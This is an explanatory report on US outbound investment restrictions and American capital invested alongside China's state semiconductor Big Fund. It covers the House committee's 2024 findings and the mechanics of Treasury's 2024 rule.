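# US outbound investment rules and American capital invested alongside China's Big Fund

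## How American money reached Chinese chip companies, and why Washington began to restrict it

Outbound investment is money that investors of one country put into companies or funds abroad. The United States has long reviewed foreign purchases of American companies, but for decades it let Americans invest in Chinese technology with few limits. Treasury rules that took effect on 2 January 2025 bar Americans from some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence, and require them to report others. Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025, and Treasury proposed a much wider rule in October 2026.

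Semiconductors, or chips, are central to the dispute because the same industry supplies phones, cars, weapons and the data centres that train AI. China's government has spent more than a decade trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. In several cases, American investors bought into the same companies as the Chinese state.

### The Big Fund

The state's main instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It grew out of guidelines that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in June 2014. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, the State Council wanted China to lead every major segment of the industry by 2030 and called for a national fund of $150 billion.

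The fund that opened that September was much smaller. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) lists its three phases as 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) in 2019, and 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. The third phase is about as large as the first two combined, and the total is roughly $96 billion. Provincial and city governments also run their own investment vehicles.

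Each phase is a separate company with its own shareholders. The third has 19 state-owned investors led by the Ministry of Finance, including state banks and investment firms tied to local governments, as Caixin reported in *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). Some accounts name the Finance Ministry as the original fund's largest owner, while Sayari's *Inside China’s Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund* puts China Development Bank Capital first and the state tobacco company second. The difference matters little, since Sayari, which sells corporate-ownership data, traces China Development Bank Capital back to the ministry. The original fund's ownership is more awkward for American co-investors because about ten per cent of it belonged to China Mobile and China Electronics Technology Group, both of which Washington has designated as Chinese military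 companies.

The Big Fund buys minority stakes in companies rather than giving them grants. Sayari found 74 direct holdings, and the fund was not the sole or majority owner of any of them. Many of the 74 are themselves investment funds with stakes in other companies, and counting two more layers of ownership brings the total to 2,793. The fund's stakes in China's two big memory-chip makers give an idea of the usual scale. Phase II directly holds about 8.7% of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), and phases I and II each hold between 11% and 12% of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), according to press reports collected in TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Stakes of this size leave plenty of room for other investors, which is how private and foreign shareholders came to invest alongside the fund.

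The Big Fund will accept lower returns than a private investor would. The OECD, in *Measuring distortions in international markets*, studied 21 large chip firms and estimated that governments gave them more than $50 billion in support between 2014 and 2018. Part of this support was below-market equity, meaning that governments bought shares on terms too generous for an ordinary investor. TechNode (2019) reported that Chinese firms received 86% of that equity, through the Big Fund, state-owned enterprises and local governments. These figures end in 2018, before the Big Fund's second and third phases began.

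The fund's investments have shifted over time. According to TrendForce, the first phase spread its money over 23 companies and 75 projects, with large sums for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, also received the second phase's biggest single investment, $1.5 billion. As of August 2026, the third phase had moved towards chipmaking equipment and materials, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and AI processors. In November, however, phase III was turning to large chip plants and acquisitions of equipment makers, according to a headline on DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* page, so the strategy may be changing again.

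The fund also sells shares, as its early phases have reached the age at which investment funds cash out. *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (Caixin, 2026) reports a series of sales from the start of that year, including shares in the chip designer Anlogic. At SMIC, by contrast, the fund has strengthened its position. In June 2026, SMIC issued 547 million shares, worth about $6 billion, to the five outside owners of a Beijing subsidiary in exchange for their 49% stake. The Big Fund was one of the five, and the swap made it SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026).

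### Three routes for American money

A company receives money when investors buy new shares from it for cash, but not when they buy existing shares from other investors. Suppose an investor pays a chip start-up $10 million for new shares. The start-up can spend that money on engineers and machines. If the investor later sells the shares to somebody else for $30 million, the start-up gets none of it. The SMIC swap is a third case, in which a company issues new shares but receives no cash because the buyers pay with something else.

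Venture capital firms mostly buy newly issued shares. A firm raises a fund from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, which supply money but leave the choice of investments to the firm's own partners. Those partners typically choose young companies with little or no revenue.

American venture firms in China ran both dollar funds and renminbi funds, which raise and invest Chinese currency. Some set up renminbi funds to get into industries where China restricts foreign investors. The US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) investigated five American firms. *The CCP's Investors* (2024), its report, found that the two kinds of fund often shared partners, contacts and the firm's name, and that some renminbi funds also had American limited partners. Sequoia Capital, one of the five, told the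 Select Committee that its Chinese arm's renminbi funds had no American limited partners.

Venture investors provide help as well as money. They join boards, find managers, and introduce customers and later investors. Walden International, a California firm with a long record in Chinese chips, told the Select Committee that it often helps its companies identify talent and connect with other investors. A partner at another firm, GGV Capital, described being "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as lay-offs. A well-known foreign backer may also reassure other investors. The committee cites research showing that companies with a foreign venture investor are more likely to list abroad and to work with prestigious banks and law firms. But foreign venture firms presumably pick companies that were already likely to do so, which weakens this evidence.

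American money can reach Chinese companies without American expertise. In 2023 Sequoia split off its Chinese business, now called HongShan. The committee expected the split to reduce the flow of American expertise, but pointed out that American endowments and pension funds could still invest in HongShan as limited partners.

The second route is a corporate investment arm, which generally invests its parent's money. The committee's report uses Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip designer Qualcomm, as its example. Intel has also held shares in the Chinese chip designer VeriSilicon, as has the Big Fund. If a corporate investor buys new shares, the Chinese company receives cash, just as it would from a venture fund. The investor's other help is likely to be narrower and more technical than a venture fund's, because a chip company knows the industry from inside and may later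 become a customer or supplier of the Chinese company.

An index fund, by contrast, holds the securities on a published list, the index, in set proportions. When the index provider adds a Chinese chipmaker, every fund that tracks the index buys the shares, usually from existing shareholders on a stock exchange. The chipmaker receives no money from such a trade, though the Big Fund does if it is the seller. The chipmaker also gets no board member or introductions, because nobody at the index fund picked the company.

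Steady demand from index funds can help a chipmaker indirectly by holding up its share price, which lets it raise more money the next time it issues stock. A place in a widely followed index may also bring a little prestige. It is hard to say how large these effects are for any one chipmaker, but they are surely smaller, dollar for dollar, than the effects of investing directly in a start-up.

### Three lists and the gap they left

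Before 2025, Washington already had several lists of Chinese companies it considered dangerous. The lists have little in common, though people often call them all blacklists.

Anyone who wants to send American goods, software or technology to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence, which Commerce may well refuse. Press reports tend to call the list an export ban, and for a company like SMIC it can come close to one. But it does not prohibit investment. Commerce listed SJSemi, a chip-packaging affiliate of SMIC, in December 2020, and Walden bought a stake in SJSemi about a year later.

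The Pentagon's 1260H List, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, identifies Chinese military companies. A listing damages a company's reputation and limits its chances of supplying the Pentagon, but does not by itself stop exports or investment.

Only Treasury's NS-CMIC List restricts investors directly. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of the companies on it. The ban also covers funds that hold those securities, so an American index fund cannot keep SMIC in its portfolio. It does not cover start-ups whose shares have never traded publicly, or any company that Treasury has not named.

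An American toolmaker needed a licence to ship a controlled etching machine to SMIC, but an American fund could legally pay a Chinese start-up to develop a rival machine. In a similar case, Walden and Qualcomm Ventures backed Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a Shanghai maker of etching tools, in its early years. The Select Committee says the company is now working to replace the foreign equipment that export controls have cut off. Investors remained free to go on "funding the next SMIC", as the committee put it.

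Adding names to the lists could not have closed this gap. Officials can list only companies they know about, and venture investors fund companies that are still a few engineers and a plan. The investors had not been defying the government. Sequoia told the committee that it entered China when American policy encouraged businesses to invest there, and the committee's own history of the period supports this account.

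### The Outbound Order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, the Outbound Order, on 9 August 2023. The Select Committee had opened its venture capital inquiries only in July 2023, according to its announcement of the report, and it published its findings in February 2024. The order therefore could not have been based on those findings, although the arguments in both are much the same.

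*Executive Order 14105* (2023) is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In the order's Federal Register text, Biden identifies the threat as the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and finds that certain American investments risk making it worse. The order covers semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. It names China only in an annex, which, according to the U.S. Treasury Department, lists the People's Republic, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern.

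The order differed from the lists mainly because it started from technologies rather than named companies. A Chinese company can fall within the restrictions because of the work it does, even if no official has heard of it. Biden told Treasury to write rules with two tiers. Americans would have to report investments that may contribute to the threat, and could not make investments that pose a "particularly acute" threat because they could significantly advance the capabilities in question.

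In the order, Biden also writes that countries of concern exploit certain "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment: standing and prominence, managerial assistance, investment and talent networks, market access, and easier access to further financing.

The case for restricting American investment depends largely on what investors bring besides money, because China has plenty of money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, two years before the order, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). These figures cover all private equity, not just chips, but they make it hard to believe that a promising Chinese chipmaker would fail for lack of American money. If Americans brought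 only money, the Big Fund and similar provincial funds could replace it, and a ban would achieve little. The Chinese government would find it harder to replace experienced board members and a well-known investor's reputation, which helps a company make contacts abroad.

The order does not estimate the value of the intangible benefits, which are inherently hard to measure. The order's argument about them applies fully to a venture partner on a chipmaker's board, less to a pension fund that is one of many limited partners, and hardly at all to an index fund.

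Donald Trump nonetheless renewed Biden's declaration of emergency in August 2025. An emergency of this kind lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Trump's notice in the Federal Register repeats the passage on intangible benefits almost word for word. The rules were already in force by then. Treasury had asked for public comment on the day Biden signed the order, published a full draft in June 2024 and issued the final version on 28 October 2024.

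## What the House committee found in 2024 about venture capital, the Big Fund and index funds

The Select Committee published two reports in 2024 on American money in Chinese technology companies, both based on bipartisan investigations. The February report covers venture capital and the April report covers index funds. Their headline figures, at least $3 billion in the first and $6.5 billion in the second, measure quite different things.

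### Five venture firms

The committee began its investigation in July 2023 with GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International, and added Sequoia Capital in October. When it announced its findings, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) explained that public investment data showed that the first four were among the leading American venture investors in Chinese AI. The five are therefore unusually active, and their habits may not be typical.

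Each firm identified its AI and chip investments and gave the House Select Committee on the CCP more detail on a smaller set the committee chose. The committee also read internal investment memos and interviewed senior executives at several firms. GSR at first refused to discuss its renminbi investments, and later withheld the exact amounts for some companies, citing Chinese data privacy rules. Another firm told the committee that its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about its funds.

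More than $1.9 billion of the $3 billion went to AI companies. Sequoia and its Chinese arm put about $1.4 billion of that into ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The remaining $500 million or so went to about two dozen companies, including makers of facial recognition software, drones and rockets.

The chip total is less certain. The committee put it at more than $1 billion in more than 150 companies in its report, but at least $1.2 billion in its announcement. Walden made about 140 of the investments and reported most of them as ranges, so its total could be anywhere from $833 million to about $2.2 billion. The report's figure is therefore conservative, and the real total could be more than twice as high.

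The committee also used a looser test for chips than for AI. It counted only AI companies that it had tied to the Chinese military, surveillance or human rights abuses, but it counted every Chinese chip company, reasoning that any investment in the industry helps China against the United States. One table in the report lists $189 million invested in chip companies that the committee links, directly or indirectly, to the military. Another lists $125 million invested in SMIC and two companies close to it. Both tables include SMIC and its packaging affiliate SJSemi. With each investment counted once, the two tables total $227 million, less than a quarter of the chip total.

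Not all of the money was American, either. The totals include investments by renminbi funds, and Sequoia said its renminbi funds had no American limited partners. Excluding these funds would greatly lower the totals for some companies. Sequoia's Chinese arm invested about $81 million in 4Paradigm, an AI company that supplies the Chinese military, and all but $5 million of it was in renminbi.

As of 2022, Walden managed at least 4.7 billion yuan (about $650 million) for Chinese government bodies, The Wire China reported in March 2025. The largest of these clients was the agency that manages state assets for the city of Hefei. So some of what the committee counted as American investment in Chinese chips was probably Chinese state money invested by an American firm. That matters a good deal for the claim that American capital built these companies, though it may not matter to anyone worried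 mainly about American expertise.

The committee argues that its totals are too low because it looked at only five firms and two technologies and received incomplete information. It is surely right about American venture investment in China as a whole. For the five firms, however, the totals are better read as a minimum for the money the firms invested than for the money Americans supplied.

### What the firms said, and how three of them split

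Several firms argued in their defence that they had invested, in the words of GGV's papers, "during an era of optimism lasting about 15 years". This defence is fair for an investment made in 2005 but weaker for one made in 2019.

GGV began investing in Megvii, a facial recognition company, in February 2019. It told the House Select Committee on the CCP that it had not known of any abuse of Megvii's technology. It also said that American banks were then working on Megvii's stock market listing, and that Megvii's prospectus described the technology as intended for civil purposes. But in a November 2018 memo, GGV had noted with approval that China's Ministry of Public Security used Megvii's products. GGV has since tried to sell its shares but found few buyers. Qualcomm Ventures sold its stake in SenseTime, a similar company, but did not finish selling until November 2022, about three years after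 the US government first blacklisted SenseTime.

The memos are the most valuable evidence in the report, because the firms wrote them for their own use before anyone was investigating. They show that some investors saw Chinese government support as a reason to invest. Walden's 2004 memo on the toolmaker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) lists this support as a "pro", and its memo on SMIC makes a similar point about the government's Five Year Plan. The memos make it hard to argue that the firms didn't know they were investing in a state priority. But they don't show that Walden shared Beijing's aims, since any investor might welcome a subsidy to a company it owned.

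Three of the five firms have separated their American and Chinese businesses. Sequoia announced its split in the summer of 2023. Until then, its American and Chinese arms had shared profits, contacts and some office functions. One of GGV's managing partners had described the firm in 2018 as "one fund" across the two countries, but it announced a split in September 2023, two months after the committee opened its inquiry. Its renminbi funds now operate as Jiyuan Capital. The Wire China reported that GSR split in March 2025 and that Walden had slowed its Chinese deals but had not split.

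The committee suspected that the first two splits might even put some American money outside the scope of the Outbound Order. In 2023 American investors were still the largest source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese arm, now HongShan.

### How much the report shows about the Big Fund

The February report contains only one sentence on the Big Fund, which says that many American venture firms have been "more than happy to help", investing alongside state funds such as this one. The supporting endnote (228) cites Qualcomm Ventures documents from 2015 about an investment in a Chinese chip company alongside a government chip fund, but names neither the company nor the fund. The claim about many firms therefore rests on one example, from a chip company's investment arm rather than an ordinary venture firm.

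"Investing alongside" can also mean either a joint deal, in which investors negotiate together and put money into a company at the same time, or shared ownership, which requires only that both hold shares at some point. Shared owners may have bought their shares many years apart without ever speaking. Readers can use company filings and announcements to check which of the two happened at SMIC, SJSemi and AMEC.

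Walden and the Big Fund were both shareholders in SMIC for more than five years. Walden first invested in 2001, about a year after SMIC was founded, and put in just over $50 million in all. The Big Fund was created in 2014. In February 2015, SMIC (2015) announced that the fund would buy 4.7 billion new shares and could nominate a director. The shares cost about $400 million and were equal to 13.1% of SMIC's existing share capital, according to Electronics360's *China Pumps Cash Into SMIC* (2015). Walden sold its last holding in January 2021. Its founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018. If the Big Fund filled its seat promptly, Tan and the fund's nominee served together for about three years.

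The clearest joint deal involved SJSemi, which does "bumping", or adding the tiny metal contacts that connect a chip to its package. In September 2015 SMIC, the Big Fund and a Qualcomm subsidiary signed a non-binding plan to invest a combined $280 million in SJSemi for a new production line, as SMIC (2015) announced in a joint statement. The head of the Big Fund called the plan a "joint collaboration" in line with China's chip industry policy. Qualcomm's chief executive said the plan would help SJSemi meet the needs of SMIC, which was already making Qualcomm's phone processors.

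The investment evidently went ahead in some form. Six years later, SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction Disposal of Subsidiary* (2021) listed SJSemi's owners as SMIC (55.87%), the Big Fund (29.31%), the packaging company JCET (8.62%) and Qualcomm (5.86%). An independent appraiser had valued SJSemi at about $710 million, which would make the Big Fund's stake worth roughly $208 million and Qualcomm's about $42 million.

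SJSemi is probably also the unnamed company in endnote 228. The year, the American investor and the type of state fund all match, and elsewhere in the report the committee quotes Qualcomm Ventures slides about a 2015 investment in SJSemi. Qualcomm had another Chinese chip venture that year, a research company with SMIC, Huawei and the research centre imec, but the partners named in Qualcomm (2015) did not include the Big Fund. Qualcomm Ventures told the committee that its staff had supported the SJSemi investment but had not found the deal. Qualcomm stopped exporting to SJSemi once SJSemi was on the Entity List.

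Walden invested in SJSemi much later, putting in $35 million in October 2021, ten months after the Entity listing. SMIC had sold its whole stake in April 2021 to seven buyers, and Walden was not among them. The Big Fund sold no shares in that transaction, so it probably still owned a large part of SJSemi when Walden invested. If so, the two were again co-owners, with no sign that they had planned anything together. Walden still held its stake when the committee reported. SJSemi has since gone public in Shanghai, on 21 April 2026, according to SJ Semiconductor's listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026).

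AMEC is a likely third case, though the evidence is thinner. Walden invested about $38 million between 2005 and 2019, and Qualcomm Ventures put in $7.1 million starting in 2006. The list of defined terms in AMEC's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2019), the prospectus for its Shanghai listing, includes the Big Fund, Qualcomm and five Walden funds, along with funds of Goldman Sachs and several Californian venture firms. Such a list can also include former shareholders, suppliers and competitors, so it does not prove that these investors held shares at the same time. The American firms certainly invested first, by eight years or more. Walden kept investing until 2019, so it could have joined a funding round with the Big Fund, but the list does not show that it did.

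The committee's labels can go out of date quickly. The report calls AMEC a designated Chinese military company, which was correct in February 2024, a few days after the Pentagon listed it. AMEC sued, and the Pentagon took it off the list that December, as The Wire China noted.

Walden's main contribution to SMIC and AMEC may have been Tan's involvement rather than money. Its stake in SMIC was small compared with the $400 million that the Big Fund paid in a single purchase. Tan, who became chief executive of Intel in March 2025, was on AMEC's board for 15 years. He has said he advised the company on strategy and team building, introduced shareholders and helped find customers. The Outbound Order describes intangible benefits of this kind.

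The evidence of American cooperation is stronger for other parts of the Chinese state than for the Big Fund. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Walden set up a chip fund with government entities in 2011 and a $500 million fund with the state-owned China Everbright in 2017. It also appears to have started one in 2018 with China Electronics Corporation, a military supplier. Walden and the state were partners in these funds, which is a closer relationship than owning shares in the same company.

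### Index funds

In its April report, *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies*, the House Select Committee on the CCP examined MSCI, the leading provider of international stock indexes, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It also used commercial data to survey the rest of the industry. It checked funds' holdings against 11 government lists, including the Entity List, the 1260H List and the NS-CMIC List.

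The survey found that 526 funds held $6.457 billion in 63 companies. Only 17 of the companies were on a list themselves. The other 46 were subsidiaries or affiliates of companies on a list, and they accounted for $5.05 billion, or 78% of the money. Funds that tracked MSCI's indexes held $3.7 billion of the total. Vanguard and BlackRock were the biggest holders, with about $1.9 billion each.

Very little of this was in chipmakers. The committee does not give a figure for the chip industry, but its list of the 16 largest holdings covers 77% of the money. The largest, at $1.1 billion, is China Overseas Land & Investment, a property developer whose parent, a state-owned builder, is on the 1260H List. Other large holdings are in mobile phone masts, telecoms equipment, nuclear power, oilfield services and trains. Only two of the 16 have much to do with chips. Daqo makes polysilicon, a raw material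 for both chips and solar panels, and Zhuzhou CRRC Times Electric makes power chips as well as train equipment.

The clearest example of a chip company among the 63 is Cambricon, which designs AI chips. It is not in the top 16, so American funds can have held no more than $128 million of its shares, about 2% of the total. SMIC is missing because Americans may not trade its shares. AMEC appears only in an appendix of companies that the Pentagon listed too late for the committee to examine. The report does not mention the Big Fund. It is a poor guide to who paid for China's chip industry, though it may be a good one to how much of Americans' savings was in companies with military connections.

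The committee's figures of $6.5 billion for financial institutions and $3.7 billion for MSCI's indexes are the value of the shares that funds owned. If share prices doubled, the figures would double even if nobody invested another dollar. The committee writes that the institutions "provided" the first amount and that the indexes "channeled" the second, which suggests that the companies received the money.

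The funds probably bought most of the shares from existing investors, so the companies received no cash from those purchases. SMIC, by contrast, could spend the Big Fund's $400 million on equipment and debt repayment.

The committee argues that a place in an index works as a "stamp of approval", because it signals to investors that a company is investable and that its shares have a certain value. This argument has some merit, but the committee does not try to measure the effect. MSCI weights companies mainly by market value, so a place in its index reflects a company's size more than its quality. China Overseas Land could presumably attract investors easily without being in the index.

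MSCI and BlackRock each argued that the other made the real decision about whether to include companies on the government's lists. MSCI said that its indexes aim to mirror a market, and index providers said that an asset manager could order a custom index without those companies. BlackRock said that it had little freedom to leave out a company that was in a fund's index. It also told the committee that some clients ask for Chinese shares, and it offers funds without any Chinese companies to those who do not want them. Neither firm offered a product that left out only the companies on the government's lists.

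The House Select Committee on the CCP rejected both arguments. It observed that BlackRock writes its own prospectuses and so decides for itself how closely a fund must follow an index. It also found that one actively managed BlackRock fund had 6.66% of its money in listed companies, compared with 4.20% for its benchmark index. BlackRock said the fund had since shrunk sharply. Against MSCI, the committee cited a 2019 decision to count mainland Chinese shares at 20% of their normal weight instead of 5%, when BlackRock had argued for 10%. This shows that MSCI exercises judgement over whole markets, but it is weaker evidence that MSCI could drop individual companies for political reasons and still claim to mirror the market.

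None of these holdings broke the law, as the committee stressed. In both reports, it asked Congress to ban investment in companies on the main government lists, and in February it also asked for restrictions on whole technologies. In April, it wanted the ban to cover index funds too. It warned that the rules Treasury was then preparing under the Outbound Order would exempt publicly traded shares.

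## How the 2024 Treasury rule works

The final rule exempted publicly traded shares, as the committee had feared. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) says in its preamble that the department focused on investments likely to bring a company both capital and intangible benefits, such as advice and contacts.

The rule stays in force until Treasury issues new regulations, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rule prohibits a deal, requires them to report it or permits it without a report.

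### Who must comply

The rule applies to "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies and funds organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The regulations also make US persons responsible for the foreign entities they control (U.S. Treasury, 2024). Control means holding more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, or acting as a fund's general partner or investment adviser.

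Under the rule, an American firm that is general partner of a renminbi fund controls it, even if every limited partner is Chinese. This matters most for venture capital, because the firm that runs a fund usually supplies little of its money. The firm must report the fund's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. For these duties, it hardly matters whose money the committee was counting in 2024.

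A split like Sequoia's ends this control if the American firm keeps none of these roles. But an American citizen who remains a partner at the Chinese firm still may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for an American. The partner can comply by staying out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes this restriction on partners as a measure against a potential loophole. The restriction covers only prohibited deals, so the same partner could approve a notifiable one and nobody would have to report it.

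### Which companies count

The target must be a "covered foreign person", which usually means a person or company with ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau that carries out an activity listed in the rule. A company has such ties if its headquarters, main place of business or legal home is there, or if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies own at least 50% of it. A Singapore start-up half owned by Chinese citizens is therefore covered if it carries out a listed activity.

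A holding company, wherever it is based, is also covered if it has a stake or board seat in, or contractual control over, Chinese companies that do listed work, and those companies together account for more than 50% of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. For example, a Cayman Islands company that gets 35% of its revenue from a Chinese chip designer and 20% from a Chinese packaging firm is covered, because the total is 55%. At 30% and 15%, it would be covered only if it passed 50% on one of the other three measures.

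This financial test applies only to companies that own a stake in another company doing listed work. A Chinese company that does listed work itself is covered even if the work brings in only 5% of its revenue. If it moved that work into a subsidiary, an investment in the parent would apparently fall outside the rule.

### Which deals count

The typical transaction covered by the rule is a purchase of shares. Convertible debt, which the lender can later exchange for shares, can count both when it is bought and when it is converted. Ordinary loans do not count, but loans that give the lender a share of profits or the right to appoint directors do. The rule also covers joint ventures anywhere in the world with Chinese partners, new sites in China that will do work listed in the rule, and some stakes in foreign investment funds.

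The rule does not cover licensing, consulting or procurement contracts unless the parties use them to evade it, according to U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). This is an odd result for a policy based on intangible benefits. The rule bars an American chip veteran from buying shares in a Chinese toolmaking start-up but allows that person to advise it for a fee, though export controls might still forbid the advice.

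### What the investor knew

An investor's obligations generally depend on what it knew at the time of the deal. Knowledge includes being aware that a fact is highly probable and, more importantly, having "reason to know" it, which covers anything a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have turned up. Treasury looks at what the investor asked the company, whether it sought contractual promises, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and whether it avoided finding out.

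The rule treats evasive answers as a warning sign. A Chinese start-up may keep quiet because of data privacy rules rather than because it has something to hide, but its American investor would still have trouble claiming ignorance.

### Prohibited and notifiable activities

| Field | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | All, including software for advanced packaging | None |
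| Chipmaking equipment | Machines for volume production of chips on wafers or for volume advanced packaging; anything exclusively for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
| Chip design | Chips at or above the performance limits in export-control entry 3A090.a; chips for use at or below 4.5 kelvin (near absolute zero) | All other chips |
| Chip fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with 128 or more layers; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less; gallium-based compound, graphene, carbon nanotube and near-absolute-zero chips | All other chips |
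| Chip packaging | Advanced packaging | All other packaging |
| Supercomputers | At least 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet | None |
| Quantum computers | All, and production of their critical components | None |
| Quantum sensors | Those for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | None |
| Quantum networks | Those for linking quantum computers, for secure communications, or for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | None |
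| AI, by use | Systems exclusively designed or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Other systems designed for those uses; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control |
| AI, by training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations |

A notifiable activity becomes prohibited if the company is on the Entity List, the NS-CMIC List or certain other government lists. The Pentagon's 1260H List is not among them. This provision would have prohibited Walden's 2021 investment in SJSemi, because SJSemi was a private packaging company on the Entity List.

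An American fund can no longer pay a private Chinese start-up to develop etching machines, which closes the gap that export controls had left.

The fabrication limits measure how finely and densely a factory can build. For logic chips, which do calculations, the nanometre figure once matched a length on the chip but now mostly labels a generation of technology. The rule therefore also names a physical feature, the non-planar transistor, which rises above the chip's surface instead of lying flat. NAND chips store data when the power is off, using stacked layers of cells, and more layers mean more storage in the same area. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and its half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the grid of cells. The design limit in 3A090.a, the Commerce Department's threshold for powerful AI processors, concerns what the finished chip can do.

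Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It differs from petaflops, which measure a supercomputer's speed. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the reporting limit but below the threshold for the general ban.

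Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The rule requires Treasury to review the compute limits periodically. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the ban applies at a tenth of the usual compute.

### Exceptions

Americans may buy any publicly traded security, on any exchange in the world, and shares in American registered funds, such as index funds, that hold Chinese chip stocks. This exception fits Treasury's focus on intangible benefits, since someone who buys a few shares on an exchange gives the company no advice. It does not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. An American who bought shares in a listed chipmaker along with the right to nominate a director, as the Big Fund did at SMIC,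 would not qualify.

The exception for publicly traded securities makes less sense if the concern is that American money will fund the companies, because a listed company can sell new shares for cash and the rule's text does not distinguish these from existing shares traded between investors. It is less clear whether the exception covers shares bought in an initial public offering, since they have not begun trading when investors agree to buy them.

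The exception also covers a company's shares once it goes public. An American fund could not have bought private shares in SJSemi in 2025 if SJSemi was still on the Entity List. Since SJSemi listed in Shanghai in April 2026, the rule has allowed the same fund to buy its shares on the exchange. A separate ban would apply if Treasury added SJSemi to the NS-CMIC List.

The rule exempts a limited partner's investment in a fund if the partner commits no more than $2 million or gets a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the partner's money for prohibited or notifiable deals. A limited partner with $3 million in a fund has hardly more influence than one with $2 million, so the limit probably does more to spare small investors the paperwork than to separate influential investors from passive ones.

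Treasury also exempted payments under binding commitments that investors made before 2 January 2025. A university endowment that committed money to a Chinese fund in 2023 can keep paying in as the manager calls for the money, possibly for years. Other exceptions cover employees' stock options, some dealings between American companies and their existing foreign subsidiaries, and purchases that remove all Chinese ownership from a company.

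### No approval in advance

The US Treasury does not review outbound investments case by case, although the US government can review and clear a foreign purchase of an American company before it happens. The Treasury also has no plans to publish a list of covered foreign persons. An investor can ask for an exemption in the national interest, but otherwise has to classify the deal and bear the risk of being wrong.

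Investors therefore pay for the lawyers and the technical research, and two of them may reach opposite conclusions about the same company, so a cautious fund may turn down a deal that a bolder one accepts. Reporting a deal to Treasury does not settle how the rule applies to it, since Treasury may reply with only an automatic receipt.

An investor must report a notifiable investment within 30 days after the deal closes, so Treasury may not learn of it until the company has the money. An investor that learns only later that a deal was covered has 30 days from that discovery to report it. The report must give the commercial reasons for the deal, its value, the stake and any board seats, and the Chinese company's covered activities. The investor must keep supporting records for ten years.

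The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Treasury raised the fixed sum from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). The fixed sum is therefore the maximum for deals worth less than about $189,000. For a $50 million deal, the maximum is $100 million. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to sell what it bought in a prohibited deal.

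Not every violation leads to a penalty. The *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) says the U.S. Treasury will weigh the harm to national security and the investor's intent and cooperation. Treasury strongly encourages investors to report their own violations, but generally gives no credit if someone else has already told the government.

### Four deals

The rule prohibits an American venture fund from buying a stake of any size in a private Chinese company that does advanced packaging. It can be hard to decide what counts as advanced, because the definition covers assembling chips side by side on a shared base or stacking them, gives examples such as vertical connections through the silicon, and then adds "other advanced methods and materials". A company that only adds metal contacts to chips, as SJSemi did at first, might be doing ordinary packaging,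 in which case the investment would be notifiable rather than prohibited. The fund would need technical as well as legal advice to determine which category applies.

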